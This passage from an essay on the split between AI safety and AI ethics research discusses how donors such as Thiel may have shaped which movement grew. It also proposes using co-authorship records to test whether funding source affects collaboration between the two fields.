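The table's biggest weakness is that it treats the grounds as separate. Donors influence which harms people study, and people hired to study distant harms tend to know others with the same interests. Donors may have decided which of several possible movements grew, although they didn't invent the subject, since Yudkowsky was worried about AI before Thiel gave him any money. If a research council had been in charge, the machine ethics researchers might have become the main voice on AI risk, and the later critics might have found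 them much easier to work with. Other backers could then have prevented hostility on more than three grounds, but only by supporting different advocates.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) leaves open how far particular funders encourage confrontation instead of cooperation. Roytburg's co-authorship records could help answer this by showing how often safety researchers whose first grants came from public agencies later wrote papers with AI ethics researchers, compared with those whose first grants came from technologists. A large difference would suggest that funding matters, although people who apply to public agencies may already be more willing to work with outsiders.
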